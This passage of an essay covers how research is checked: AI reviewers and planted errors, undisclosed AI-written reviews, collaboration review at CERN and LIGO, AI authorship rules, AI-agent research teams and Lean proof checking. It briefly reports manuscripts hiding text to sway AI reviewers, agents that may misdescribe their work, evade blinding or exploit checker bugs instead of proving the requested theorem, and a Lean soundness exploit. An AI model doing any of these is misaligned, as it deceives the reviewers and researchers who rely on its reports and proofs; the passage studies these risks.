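AI systems also decided whether a review had found a planted error. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, a panel of three models was unanimous in 93.5% of cases, and the team calls the process highly self-consistent. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy if the models share faults, and a person checked the panel's decisions on only one paper.

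Accidental errors may be harder to find than planted ones. *Beyond Imitation* tested its system on papers withdrawn from arXiv, and under one of its two scoring rules the system found the error in 24.8% of the mathematics papers. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, the best systems found more than 70% of the mathematical errors planted in each set of papers. The systems and scoring methods differed, so the type of error may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a researcher who plants an error has to be able to describe it and put it in a particular place, while a real proof may fail because of an unstated assumption.

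### AI reviews that nobody ordered

Some reviewers now submit AI-written reviews on their own initiative. Emi (2025) covered the reviews of all 19,490 papers under consideration for the 2026 ICLR conference and labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%) as AI-generated. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports these figures and says it validated the labels.

The 21% figure comes from a detector, not from reviewers' admissions. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human reviews and caught every AI-generated one, the true share would be about 17%. If it missed some AI-generated reviews, the share would be higher. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) lists earlier estimates in a similar range, including at least 15.8% of reviews with some AI assistance at ICLR 2024. It also cites a biomedical study in which existing detectors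 mistook 82.8% of AI-written reviews for human ones. The paper's own detector was 99.6% accurate in tests, but its human examples dated from 2016 and 2017 and its AI examples came from much later models. It might do less well on reviews that people write now, perhaps with some AI help.

Undisclosed AI reviews matter for independence because an editor will count them as separate human opinions. If 21% of reviews are AI-generated and they are spread at random, about one in five papers with four reviews will have at least two AI-generated ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that AI reviews of the same paper vary less than human ones. Văduva and colleagues note that some manuscripts have contained text meant to sway AI reviewers.

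### Errors found or agreement with human scores

You et al. would rather have AI systems act as auditors that look for faults and leave evidence others can inspect than have them imitate human reviewers. Developers often judge an AI reviewer by how closely its scores or comments match those of people, but You et al. think this is the wrong target. An AI system trained to predict human scores will reproduce reviewers' reliance on superficial signs, and a conference that uses it will get more scores without doing any more checking.

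The experiments on human reviewers support them. An AI system that imitated the *BMJ*'s reviewers perfectly would miss about 70% of the major errors, even though its measured agreement with those reviewers would be perfect. Ma adds a practical reason, which is that reviewers most need help checking whether a paper's claims hold. They can often form a first impression of its novelty and significance from the abstract and their knowledge of the field, but checking the claims requires tracing the whole argument.

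OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 human reviews from machine-learning conferences, found 1.7% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in machine-learning papers. GPT-5.5, given a one-sentence instruction, found 63.9%. The size of the models may explain this gap better than the training on human reviews, because a second small model, built to detect errors, found only 2.8%. To test the effect of imitating human reviewers fairly, researchers could train two copies of one large model, one to match human scores and the other to find errors.

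Error counts can mislead because an AI reviewer can raise its count by objecting to everything, and somebody has to read the objections. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a short list of the kinds of error to look for, it found 68.9% of the planted astrophysics errors, up from 60.5% without it. But on the original papers, which had no planted errors, the share of its objections that were false rose from 8.7% to 17.1%. Litvak did not measure false alarms, although one version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on ten papers.

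In *Enhancing Research Integrity in Abstract Submissions With a Hybrid AI-Human Review Process*, Goodell, Beaty and colleagues screened 8,477 conference abstracts for signs of misconduct or carelessness. An AI tool flagged 42, and human reviewers cleared only three of those. The team, which included employees of the tool's owner, called the process accurate. But they reported no check of the abstracts it didn't flag, so the number of problems the tool missed is unknown.

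Planted errors could also become one more superficial target if developers tune their systems to find them. Finding errors is only part of a reviewer's job, since a paper can be free of mistakes and still not be worth publishing. Respondents to the AAAI survey complained most often that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. For novelty and importance, comparison with experienced people may be the best test, even though they often disagree with each other. You et al. are right about correctness, provided that developers count false alarms as well as misses and also test their systems on real errors.

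An editor who already has one reviewer needs to know how many errors a second would find that the first missed. The commercial tool Refine.ink found 57 of Litvak's errors, ranking sixth of eleven systems, but it added more to the best single model's findings than any other system did. It cost about $50 per paper instead of 30 cents.

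## Research teams in which no member can check the whole result

A 2015 paper measuring the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors from the two largest experiments at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. No author could have checked the whole result, because it depended on sensors, magnets, software and statistics that each take years to learn. An outside referee could check even less, because a referee can't build a second detector to review a paper. Large teams therefore do most of the checking themselves, before anyone outside sees the result.

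### How ATLAS and CMS review their own papers

A typical paper from either ATLAS or CMS lists around 3,000 authors. Both experiments study proton collisions in the same collider, and their procedures are roughly the same, though they differ in detail.

An *analysis group*, which may have five members or a hundred, proposes a measurement and reports on it regularly to a larger working group. Other groups work out, for instance, how to convert a detector reading into an electron's energy, and every analysis uses their corrections and uncertainty estimates rather than starting from raw signals. The analysis group describes its methods in an internal note, usually much longer than the eventual paper.

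The collaboration then appoints a few members who did not work on the analysis to review it. ATLAS calls this group an editorial board, and CMS calls it an analysis review committee. The reviewers may spend months on one paper, and unlike most journal referees, they can look at the data and the code, ask for an extra test and discuss the outcome a week later.

Many analyses are *blind* up to this point, meaning the group has not looked at the data where a new particle would show up. It chooses its methods using simulations and neighbouring data where it expects no signal. Without blinding, a group could try several reasonable ways of selecting collisions and keep the one that gave the most exciting result. Once the reviewers are satisfied, the group looks at the hidden data and has to report what it finds. CMS looked at its new Higgs data in mid-June 2012, about three weeks before the announcement.

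Next, the draft goes to the whole collaboration, usually for a week or two. Any member may comment, and the analysis group has to answer. Most members probably don't read most drafts closely, but a specialist in electron measurements can spot a mistake about electrons in a paper on something else. The collaboration's leaders then approve the paper for submission to a journal.

Reviewers can stop a weak claim from becoming official. In April 2011 somebody leaked a note in which a few members of the ATLAS collaboration claimed a possible sign of the Higgs boson at a mass of 115 GeV. The note had not been reviewed, and the collaboration found no such signal when it analyzed more data.

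Comparing results between ATLAS and CMS provides a further check. The two experiments have differently designed detectors and keep their results from each other until those results are ready. In July 2012, both announced a new particle at 125 to 126 GeV, each with a significance of about five sigma. If there were no particle, chance alone would produce an excess that large about once in 3.5 million tries.

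Agreement between the two experiments is less convincing when each signal is weak. In December 2015 both reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at around 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about a possible new particle, but the excess disappeared in 2016 with more data. Neither experiment had claimed a discovery or, as far as anyone knows, made a mistake. They look for new particles in so many places that a few coincidences are to be expected. They also share a collider and many of the same simulation programs and theoretical calculations, so an error in any of those could affect both.

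### A signal planted at LIGO

None of this shows how often a large collaboration would miss something real. Physicists at LIGO, which looks for gravitational waves with detectors in Louisiana and Washington state, tested this by letting a very small team secretly move the detectors' mirrors as a passing wave would. Everyone else knew that this might happen, but not when.

On 16 September 2010, software flagged a strong signal within minutes, and the collaboration alerted astronomers so they could point telescopes at its apparent source. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so members named it the Big Dog. They spent six months examining it with colleagues from the Virgo detector in Italy and drafted a paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves. At a meeting in California in March 2011, the leaders revealed that the signal was fake.

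Members had estimated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in 7,000 years, although they had far less data than that. They make such estimates by shifting one detector's data in time relative to the other's by more than a wave takes to travel between them, so any match that then appears must be a coincidence. Shifting a month of data in a thousand different ways provides about 83 years of pure noise.

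The Big Dog test showed that the collaboration could take a strong signal from detection to a finished paper. One success doesn't establish how reliably it could do so, and in an earlier test in 2007, members noticed the planted signal but decided it was too weak to announce. This kind of test resembles planting errors in manuscripts, but it covers a whole organisation at once and takes hundreds of people months of work. When a real gravitational wave arrived in September 2015, one of the collaboration's first steps was to confirm that nobody had planted it.

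### OPERA's neutrinos

OPERA was a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that recorded neutrinos sent through the Earth from CERN, 730 km away. In September 2011 its team of about 160 physicists reported that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would. Light takes 2.4 milliseconds to cover the distance, so the neutrinos appeared to be faster than light by about one part in 40,000, which should be impossible under Einstein's theory of relativity.

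The team had been careful. It had collected three years of data, brought in outside specialists to calibrate the clocks, and calculated a significance of six sigma. It had also analyzed the data blind, using outdated calibration values until the final step so that it could not see which way the result was heading. Some members still thought the announcement premature and declined to sign the paper. The leaders presented the result as an anomaly they could not explain and asked other physicists to examine it.

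Some critics suspected that the long pulses of protons used to make the neutrinos had blurred the timing. The team repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses and got almost the same answer. In February 2012, it reported that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time from a GPS receiver had not been fully screwed in. The loose connection delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the detector's clock ran behind and the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. A second fault, in an oscillator, had partly hidden the first. In March, ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, recorded neutrinos arriving when light would have. OPERA's spokesperson and its physics coordinator resigned soon afterwards.

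Blinding had protected the result from wishful thinking and the large sample had protected it from chance, but the same faulty clock timed every neutrino. The repeat with shorter pulses used that clock too, so it was hardly a check on this error. A referee working from the paper could not have discovered the loose cable either. Finding it took people who could inspect the equipment and who compared its timing with that of a neighbouring detector.

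### A proof spread over hundreds of papers

A mathematical proof can also be too large for one person to check. A *group* is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections that leave a square looking the same. *Finite simple groups* are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, known as sporadic groups. The largest of these, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

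Habgood-Coote and Tanswell (2023), in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, argue that the standing of the classification of finite simple groups unavoidably depends on the community that proved it. More than a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof. Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to being their manager, proposed a 16-step plan in 1971 and later estimated that the proof took up 300 to 500 papers and 5,000 to 10,000 pages. By 1994 the estimate had risen to 10,000 to 15,000 pages. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell take this imprecision as a sign that even Gorenstein did not have a complete view of the proof.

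Group theorists had nothing like CERN's internal review. The mathematician who summarised one 260-page paper for a reviewing journal admitted that he had neither read nor followed all the details. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter. When asked about it later, he said, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee."

Gorenstein announced that the proof had been completed in February 1981, but one large case, the quasithin groups, rested on a faulty sketch. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled this gap in 2004 with a monograph of about 1,000 pages. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, note that Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later filled in another case that had been omitted.

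The papers also contain many smaller mistakes, which group theorists call *local errors* and accept because they believe experts could correct them with known methods. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof with only such errors *fixable*. They point out that this depends on who is still around to fix it, so a proof could stop being fixable even if its text stayed the same. They also concede that nobody has drawn a clear line between local and serious errors, so a sceptic can suspect that the label merely makes errors sound harmless.

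Specialists have defended the classification of finite simple groups by arguing that if a group were missing, one of the many people working in the area would have noticed. People often reason this way. For example, someone can know that her country is not at war because she would have heard. The inference is good if reliable people are looking, they have had enough time, they would report what they found, and the report would reach the person making the inference. The condition about reporting is doubtful here, because mathematicians do not routinely publish the errors they find in old papers.

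When everyone searches in the same way, they might all miss a group that escapes the standard methods. When someone asked John Thompson, one of the field's leading figures, whether he could find such a group, he answered, "absolutely not. No chance." People also made the argument from silence around 1980, when the proof still lacked the quasithin case. The argument is stronger now, provided that people are still reading the old papers.

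Many of the people who understood the proof best have died or retired. In 2015 Smith explained why he and his colleagues wanted to write their ideas down: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Since the 1980s a small team has been writing a second version of the proof, planned at eleven volumes and 3,000 to 4,000 pages. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes this as an effort to produce a proof that one person might be able to grasp in full. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell doubt that it will ever be short or simple enough for that, but they value it for correcting errors and recording results that specialists knew but never published.

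### Each member, the group or nobody

According to Hardwig's argument, any member of such a team can know the result by relying on the others. On this view, when a paper on the Higgs boson has 3,000 authors, each of them knows that the particle exists, as does anyone who reads about it and has good reason to trust CERN.

In *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge* (2014), Jeroen de Ridder argues that when researchers depend on one another strongly enough, no single member of the team can have the justification that scientific knowledge requires. Only the members together have it, so the knowledge is collective. If he is right, a physicist who wrote part of the software for a detector used to find the Higgs boson knows of the particle's existence in the same way as a well-informed journalist, though she can justify her own part of the work much better.

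K. Brad Wray, in *Who has scientific knowledge?* (2007), agrees that a research team can know something, because its members depend on each other and are organised to reach a goal, and because the team can adopt a view that differs from its members' own. He denies that a whole research field can know anything. ATLAS has rules for adopting a result, so it would presumably qualify as a team. Group theorists had no such rules, but they followed Gorenstein's plan and dropped problems when they found that someone else was working on them, so they were more than just a field.

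Members can also know something that their group does not. LSE's *Who Knows?* gives the example of jurors who each have good evidence that a defendant is guilty but are not allowed to use it as a jury. Similarly, many physicists at ATLAS may have been privately convinced of a result before the collaboration finished reviewing it.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish between knowing that the classification theorem is true and knowing its proof. The first requires only good testimony. The second requires understanding how the proof works and being able to carry it out, which no individual has ever been able to do. They do not think the community is a single agent with beliefs and aims, and would agree with Wray on that. But they argue that the community can still know the proof *between its members*, as NASA can know how to build a spacecraft when one engineer understands the fuel and another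 the software. Some members must also know how the parts fit together.

This seems the best of the three accounts, partly because it explains how a group can be wrong about what it knows. For a group to know a proof, the parts have to add up to the whole. From 1981 to 2004 the quasithin part was missing, so nobody knew the proof, individually or together, even though most specialists believed it was complete.

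The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has doubts even about the later period, because the available proof still seems to rely on papers that cite other papers that never appeared. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think this justifies raising the question, though they do not share his scepticism. Whether the community knows the proof today depends on whether living people or readable texts cover every part of it, which mathematicians could find out by drawing up a list.

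### Who can answer for the whole paper

In *Accountability and values in radically collaborative research* (2014), the philosophers Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Rebecca Kukla worry more about responsibility than about knowledge. They describe a crisis of accountability in projects that divide work among many people with different training. The participants choose methods based partly on their interests and on which mistakes they consider worse. The result combines these choices, and there may be nobody who can justify the combination.

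In a hypothetical drug trial at twenty hospitals, some doctors admit borderline patients because they want the sickest people to have a chance of treatment, and others leave them out to keep the patients comparable. A statistician who doesn't know about this pools the data, and a hired writer drafts the paper. Each of them can defend what they did, but if a critic asks why the drug appears to work only in certain hospitals, the paper may have no author who can answer.

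Hardwig's chains of experts do not quite have this problem, because each expert can answer for one link and the links fit together in a known way. Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla want collaborations to produce a model of themselves that shows who makes which choices, what interests they have and how these could affect the result. ATLAS and CMS already have part of such a model in their internal notes, where a reviewer can look up which group supplied a correction and how uncertain it is. Mo is less worried about teams of people than the three philosophers are, because every contributor to a large project can still explain their role and face consequences for misconduct.

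OPERA's leaders resigned even though no leader can inspect every cable. Whether or not this was fair, it shows that people can hold someone accountable for a whole result without expecting them to have checked all of it.

### Why journals do not accept AI systems as authors

In early 2023 several papers listed ChatGPT as an author, and publishers quickly wrote rules against it. The argument behind these rules runs as follows:

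1. The authors of a paper must be able to answer for it.
2. An AI system cannot answer for a paper.
3. So an AI system cannot be an author.
4. Someone has to answer for every published paper, so a person must do so, however much of the work an AI system did.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to have contributed substantially to the research, helped write the paper or revise it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Being accountable means making sure questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part are investigated and resolved. The ICMJE says chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot take this responsibility. It asks authors to disclose their use of AI and check the output, which can sound authoritative even when it is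 wrong.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, took the same position in February 2023. It adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or enter into copyright agreements. Under its guidance, human authors are fully responsible even for the parts an AI tool wrote.

Members of large teams already vouch for parts they cannot check. A specialist in magnets can be an author of a Higgs paper without understanding its statistics, so the inability to check everything cannot be what rules out an AI system. The ICMJE's rules partly account for this. Authors need not be able to check every part, but they should know which co-author is responsible for which part and have confidence in their co-authors' integrity. If someone questions the statistics, the magnet specialist can say whom to ask. A team that gave the statistics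 to an AI system has nobody to name unless one of its human members takes responsibility for them.

Another objection to the first premise comes from the classification project. Gorenstein died in 1992 but is listed as an author of volumes published long afterwards. He cannot answer for them, but his co-authors can, and nobody finds it strange that he gets credit. This suggests that not every author has to be answerable, as long as somebody is. The argument therefore supports its fourth step better than its third. Journals need a further reason to keep AI systems off the list of authors. One such reason is the risk that people would shift blame onto a listed system, which seems good enough for now.

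The rules may also leave some papers with no eligible author. A person who tells a system to find something interesting and then submits what comes back has hardly made a substantial contribution. The ICMJE's conditions would then exclude both the person and the system, for different reasons. A journal could reject such a paper or ask a specialist to work through it and take responsibility for it. The specialist would have a new kind of role, closer to a guarantor than an author.

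Stoyanov and Ilieva support the fourth step with a thought experiment. A lead researcher sets the problem and the standards, delegates the work to a human team, examines the results and decides what to publish. If AI systems replace some or all of the team, the leader's duties stay the same. That seems true, but the members of a human team can also answer for the work they did, whereas the leader of a team of AI systems is the only person who can. One responsible person may not be enough for a large project.

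### A paper with every paragraph labelled

The mathematician Johannes Schmitt alone took responsibility for work by several AI systems in *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (2025). He marked paragraphs to show whether a person or an AI system had written them, and linked to many of the conversations behind the paper.

The result concerns numbers that geometers attach to lists of whole numbers with a fixed sum. In the simplest case, the number for a list e₁, …, eₙ is (n − 3)! / (e₁! ⋯ eₙ!). With six entries that add up to 3, the list (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) gets 1, (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gets 3 and (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) gets 6. The number is larger when the total is spread more evenly. Schmitt conjectured that an even spread also gives the maximum in the harder cases, which have no such formula. Several AI models proved the conjecture without human help.

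GPT-5 produced the proof that Schmitt published. The proof takes two entries and shifts their total between them one unit at a time, which gives a sequence S₀, S₁, …, S_q. The sequence reads the same forwards and backwards, and each number satisfies Sₜ² ≥ Sₜ₋₁Sₜ₊₁. Any sequence of positive numbers with these two properties rises towards the middle and then falls. So moving a unit from the larger entry to the smaller never lowers the result, and repeating this leads to an even list.

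Schmitt found the proof correct, but a remark after it gave the wrong formula for the simplest case. For (3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), that formula gives 0.4 instead of 1. In other attempts, some models gave false counterexamples, and at least one cited a nonexistent 2018 journal article. The article's supposed page numbers overlapped with those of a real paper on another subject.

Schmitt had no experience with Lean, so two AI systems wrote the Lean version of part of the argument in about a day. He did not edit the code. Lean checked this part, and Schmitt wrote the remaining, geometric part himself. The paper labels who wrote what and separately marks the statements that Lean has checked.

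These check marks are arguably more useful to a reader than the labels, because a reader looking for errors needs to know whether and how anyone has checked a paragraph, not just where it came from. Schmitt's labels still help assign credit and let outsiders judge what the systems could do by themselves.

The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* (2025) objects that labelling every paragraph takes time and may become impractical as AI use becomes routine. It also points out that the line between human and AI work is often unclear, since a person writes the prompt and then selects and corrects the output. For example, Schmitt's published proof was selected from several attempts, and readers learn this from his appendix on methods, not from the coloured bars. For most papers, such an appendix and a note of who checked each part would probably be enough.

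### Teams that include AI agents

Schmitt could read his AI systems' entire proof. A project with hundreds of AI agents would be more like ATLAS, and some of the methods large teams use would work in such a project with little change.

AI agents can divide up a task. Nie and colleagues used them to translate parts of the classification proof into Lean, producing more than 994,000 lines of code in about seven months. Some agents translated statements from books and papers, some proved them, and others reconciled parts that did not fit together. For example, two sources might define the same object differently, so their translations could not be combined even though each was faithful. Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla raise a similar worry about research outside mathematics. Lean can detect many such mismatches, but in most fields a person would have to look for them.

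Internal review transfers less well to teams of AI agents. In a small test by Nie and colleagues, only six of ten translations were correct before review, so their system does not let an agent finish until a reviewer approves. An ATLAS reviewer trained at a different university from the analysts and may have spent years on a different part of the detector. But two agents that run on the same model have much more in common and are more likely to miss the same errors. A team could reduce the problem by giving the reviewing agent different data and tools, and by having people review the most important steps.

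Blind analysis may work better with AI agents than with people, because a team can deny an agent access to the hidden data, whereas a person might still hear about it from colleagues. Blinding is also more necessary with agents because they can try more ways of selecting the data. A physicist might try five before stopping, but an agent can try a hundred overnight. If each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the agent would almost certainly find at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is over 99%). Blinding fails if the model has already seen the data in training, or if the agent finds a way around the restriction.

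A team could also plant signals, as LIGO did, to test whether its agents detect a real effect. Planting a faulty calibration would be just as useful, since OPERA's problem was a false result that survived every routine test. These trials would burden researchers much less than LIGO's Big Dog did, because no one would have to put their career on hold while the agents analyzed a fake. The team could therefore run enough trials to estimate how often its agents catch planted signals and faults.

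Agents can keep far more complete logs than people do. Mo suggests stopping the agents at *checkpoints* until a person has reviewed the work, for instance when they move from exploring ideas to testing one, when they have used a certain amount of computing time, or when a result looks odd. But a log contains only what was recorded, so even a perfect log of OPERA's analysis would not have shown that anything was wrong with the cable.

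Other safeguards depend on the members being people. Mo gives three reasons why scientists accept a colleague's explanation even though they can't observe the colleague's thinking: a colleague who gives bad explanations loses credibility, one who commits misconduct can lose a career, and others can ask follow-up questions. None of these safeguards works well with AI agents, which have no career to lose and may misdescribe their own work.

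As a partial substitute for questioning, a team can return an agent to an earlier point in its work, change one assumption and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. This is impossible with a human colleague, and it can show what the conclusion depends on, whatever the agent says about it.

The refusal to sign is harder to replace. The OPERA members who kept their names off the paper gave up a share in what might have been a historic discovery, so others could infer that their doubts were serious. Teams should make sure that an agent flags its doubts, but the agent gives up nothing by doing so. A thousand copies of one model may also all raise the same doubt or all fail to raise it.

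Since agents cannot be sanctioned, Mo wants papers to state which person is responsible for verifying each AI contribution. This only works if that person has time to do it. Suppose one researcher answers for ten agents, and each agent makes forty decisions a day that deserve ten minutes' thought. Checking them all would take about 67 hours a day. Stoyanov and Ilieva say that a name on the paper is not enough without real control over the work, and this researcher would have very little. ATLAS and CMS hold back a paper until their reviewers have finished, and a team that uses AI agents would also have to be willing to let finished work wait.

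## Proofs checked by computer

When a proof is too long for people to check, mathematicians can write it in a form that a computer program checks step by step. One team spent more than eleven years doing this for a proof about stacking oranges. In November 2026 volunteers checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way in about a day, though an AI system had already helped write the code.

### The Kepler conjecture

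Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. They reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 local ones, then solved around 100,000 optimisation problems by computer to rule out anything denser. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

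The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. After four years they said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. They could follow the written argument but could not certify all the computer calculations, and eventually gave up trying. The journal published the proof in 2005.

Most scientists would be happy with 99%. But mathematicians build theorems on top of one another, so even small doubts soon add up.

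In January 2003 Hales announced a project called Flyspeck to write out the whole proof, including the calculations, in the language of a proof assistant. More than twenty people worked on it, using two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and finished in August 2014. Checking one family of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Readers no longer had to trust Hales's original programs, because the proof assistants had checked the calculations as well as the text.

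### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the recent cases use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in the early 2010s. In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. Here is a very small one:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is true. The second line is the proof. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, a proof of p followed by a proof of q, so h.1 proves p and h.2 proves q. Putting them in the opposite order gives a proof of "q and p". If the author had written ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, Lean would have reported an error, because the first item must be a proof of q, and h.1 is a proof of p.

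Nobody could write a long proof in this much detail by hand. Authors use *tactics*, which are small programs that search for the missing pieces. A large outer part of Lean then turns the result into a complete proof in a much simpler core language, and the kernel checks that proof. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel "untrusted search", including any code that a language model writes. Nonsense from a tactic or a model does no harm as long as the kernel rejects it.

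Readers can therefore rely on the kernel instead of the author. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics: nobody can check every result they need, so mathematicians tend to use papers by people they know or from journals they trust. If a paper comes with a formal proof, they can use it wherever it appeared. This is especially helpful with AI-written proofs, because their authors have little or no track record and their style no longer indicates whether they are correct. But the kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the result is interesting. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

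### What a checked proof depends on

Someone who believes a theorem because "it was checked in Lean" is relying on an argument like this:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
2. The proof uses no assumptions beyond those that mathematicians accept.
3. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
4. Somebody ran the checker on this proof, and the checker accepted it.
5. So the theorem is true, provided that the accepted assumptions are.

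Any of the first four can be false. Shortly before the organisers of First Proof revealed their solutions, Tao warned that a Lean certificate can be "unsatisfactory or even worthless" if an AI system wrote the code without supervision from a Lean expert. He said the proof may add axioms or rely on malicious *metaprogramming* (code that runs while Lean processes the file), or the formal statement may contain a subtle error that lets someone prove it on a technicality.

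Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a faulty statement in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. If someone types this into Lean for all natural numbers, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a statement, but nobody will be able to prove it.

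A formal statement that is too easy is more dangerous than a false one, because it can be proved and the mistake may go unnoticed. Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is a sum of three fractions of the form 1/a + 1/b + 1/c, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The conjecture is still open, but someone who typed it into Lean using natural numbers throughout could prove it in a few lines. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 4/5 is 0, and so is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2. Lean's kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not establish the conjecture.

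The second premise is easier to test. Lean has three standard axioms: roughly, that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that a proof may treat equivalent objects as the same, and that it may pick an element from any nonempty collection. An author could add a fourth axiom that asserts the theorem itself, but a short command lists every axiom a proof depends on.

This command also exposes less obvious tricks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fault that the security company found while testing an AI code-review tool. When Lean cut a piece out of a text at an impossibly distant position, its logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Someone could use this disagreement to prove that an empty text was not empty, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The company used it to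 "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and the editor displayed blue check marks beside them. Lean's kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms revealed the trick because it had a fourth entry, which showed that a reader also had to trust Lean's compiler.

Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so malicious code could interfere with the process checking it. Careful reviewers therefore export the finished proof to a plain data file and check that file with a separate program.

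### A false disproof and the search for better checkers

The third premise failed in July 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published Lean code, produced with help from AI, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The kernel accepted the code because it skipped a check on part of an unusual kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. The developers had a fix within an hour, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

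Lean's users already rechecked proofs with other kernels to guard against such faults. The usual reason, according to Hindustan Times, is that a bug in a kernel written in one programming language is unlikely to be present in a kernel written in another. Yet a week-old copy of the main alternative, nanoda, also accepted the false disproof. It made the check that Lean's kernel had skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed just before. The disproof happened to exploit both bugs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

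The false disproof shows a limit of relying on independent checkers. If two checkers each wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million. This estimate applies to bad proofs that arise by accident. A system that searches for anything the checkers will accept may find one of these rare proofs, because it can keep trying. Checkers' faults can also be related. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had carried over the relevant part of the official code.

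Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, blamed Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argued that Lean's kernel contains too much, including rules for complicated definitions that Isabelle and HOL Light build outside the kernel from a few simple principles. He also compared storing full proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car that breaks down when the first one does, and said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

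Paulson's criticism of the kernel's size seems fair, but his doubts about second checkers soon looked too strong. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel and found several. Nanoda caught all of them, as de Moura reported two days after Paulson's post, which shows that a second checker can catch what the first one misses. Paulson's remark may still be true as he meant it, because these mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from false proofs that somebody had announced.

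Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls people starting to worry that AI agents might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. He had not yet seen an agent do this without being told to, but models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean and other proof assistants. The developers responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers, and a public collection now has 36 of them.

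Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker that came with a proof of its own correctness. At the end of July he began working on one with Claude, which became *con-leche*. Its proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory, meaning that the whole collection can be read as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept one.

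*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) sets out the conditions on this guarantee. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. An assumption like this is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a serious enough bug in that kernel could undermine it. The proof also covers only con-leche's algorithm, while the program that runs depends on a compiler and other software as well. To reduce this last risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, *con-ron*, follows the same algorithm. This helps because a fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's too.

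Since October 2026, Lean has come with the proof checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs all four. Con-leche can recheck all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

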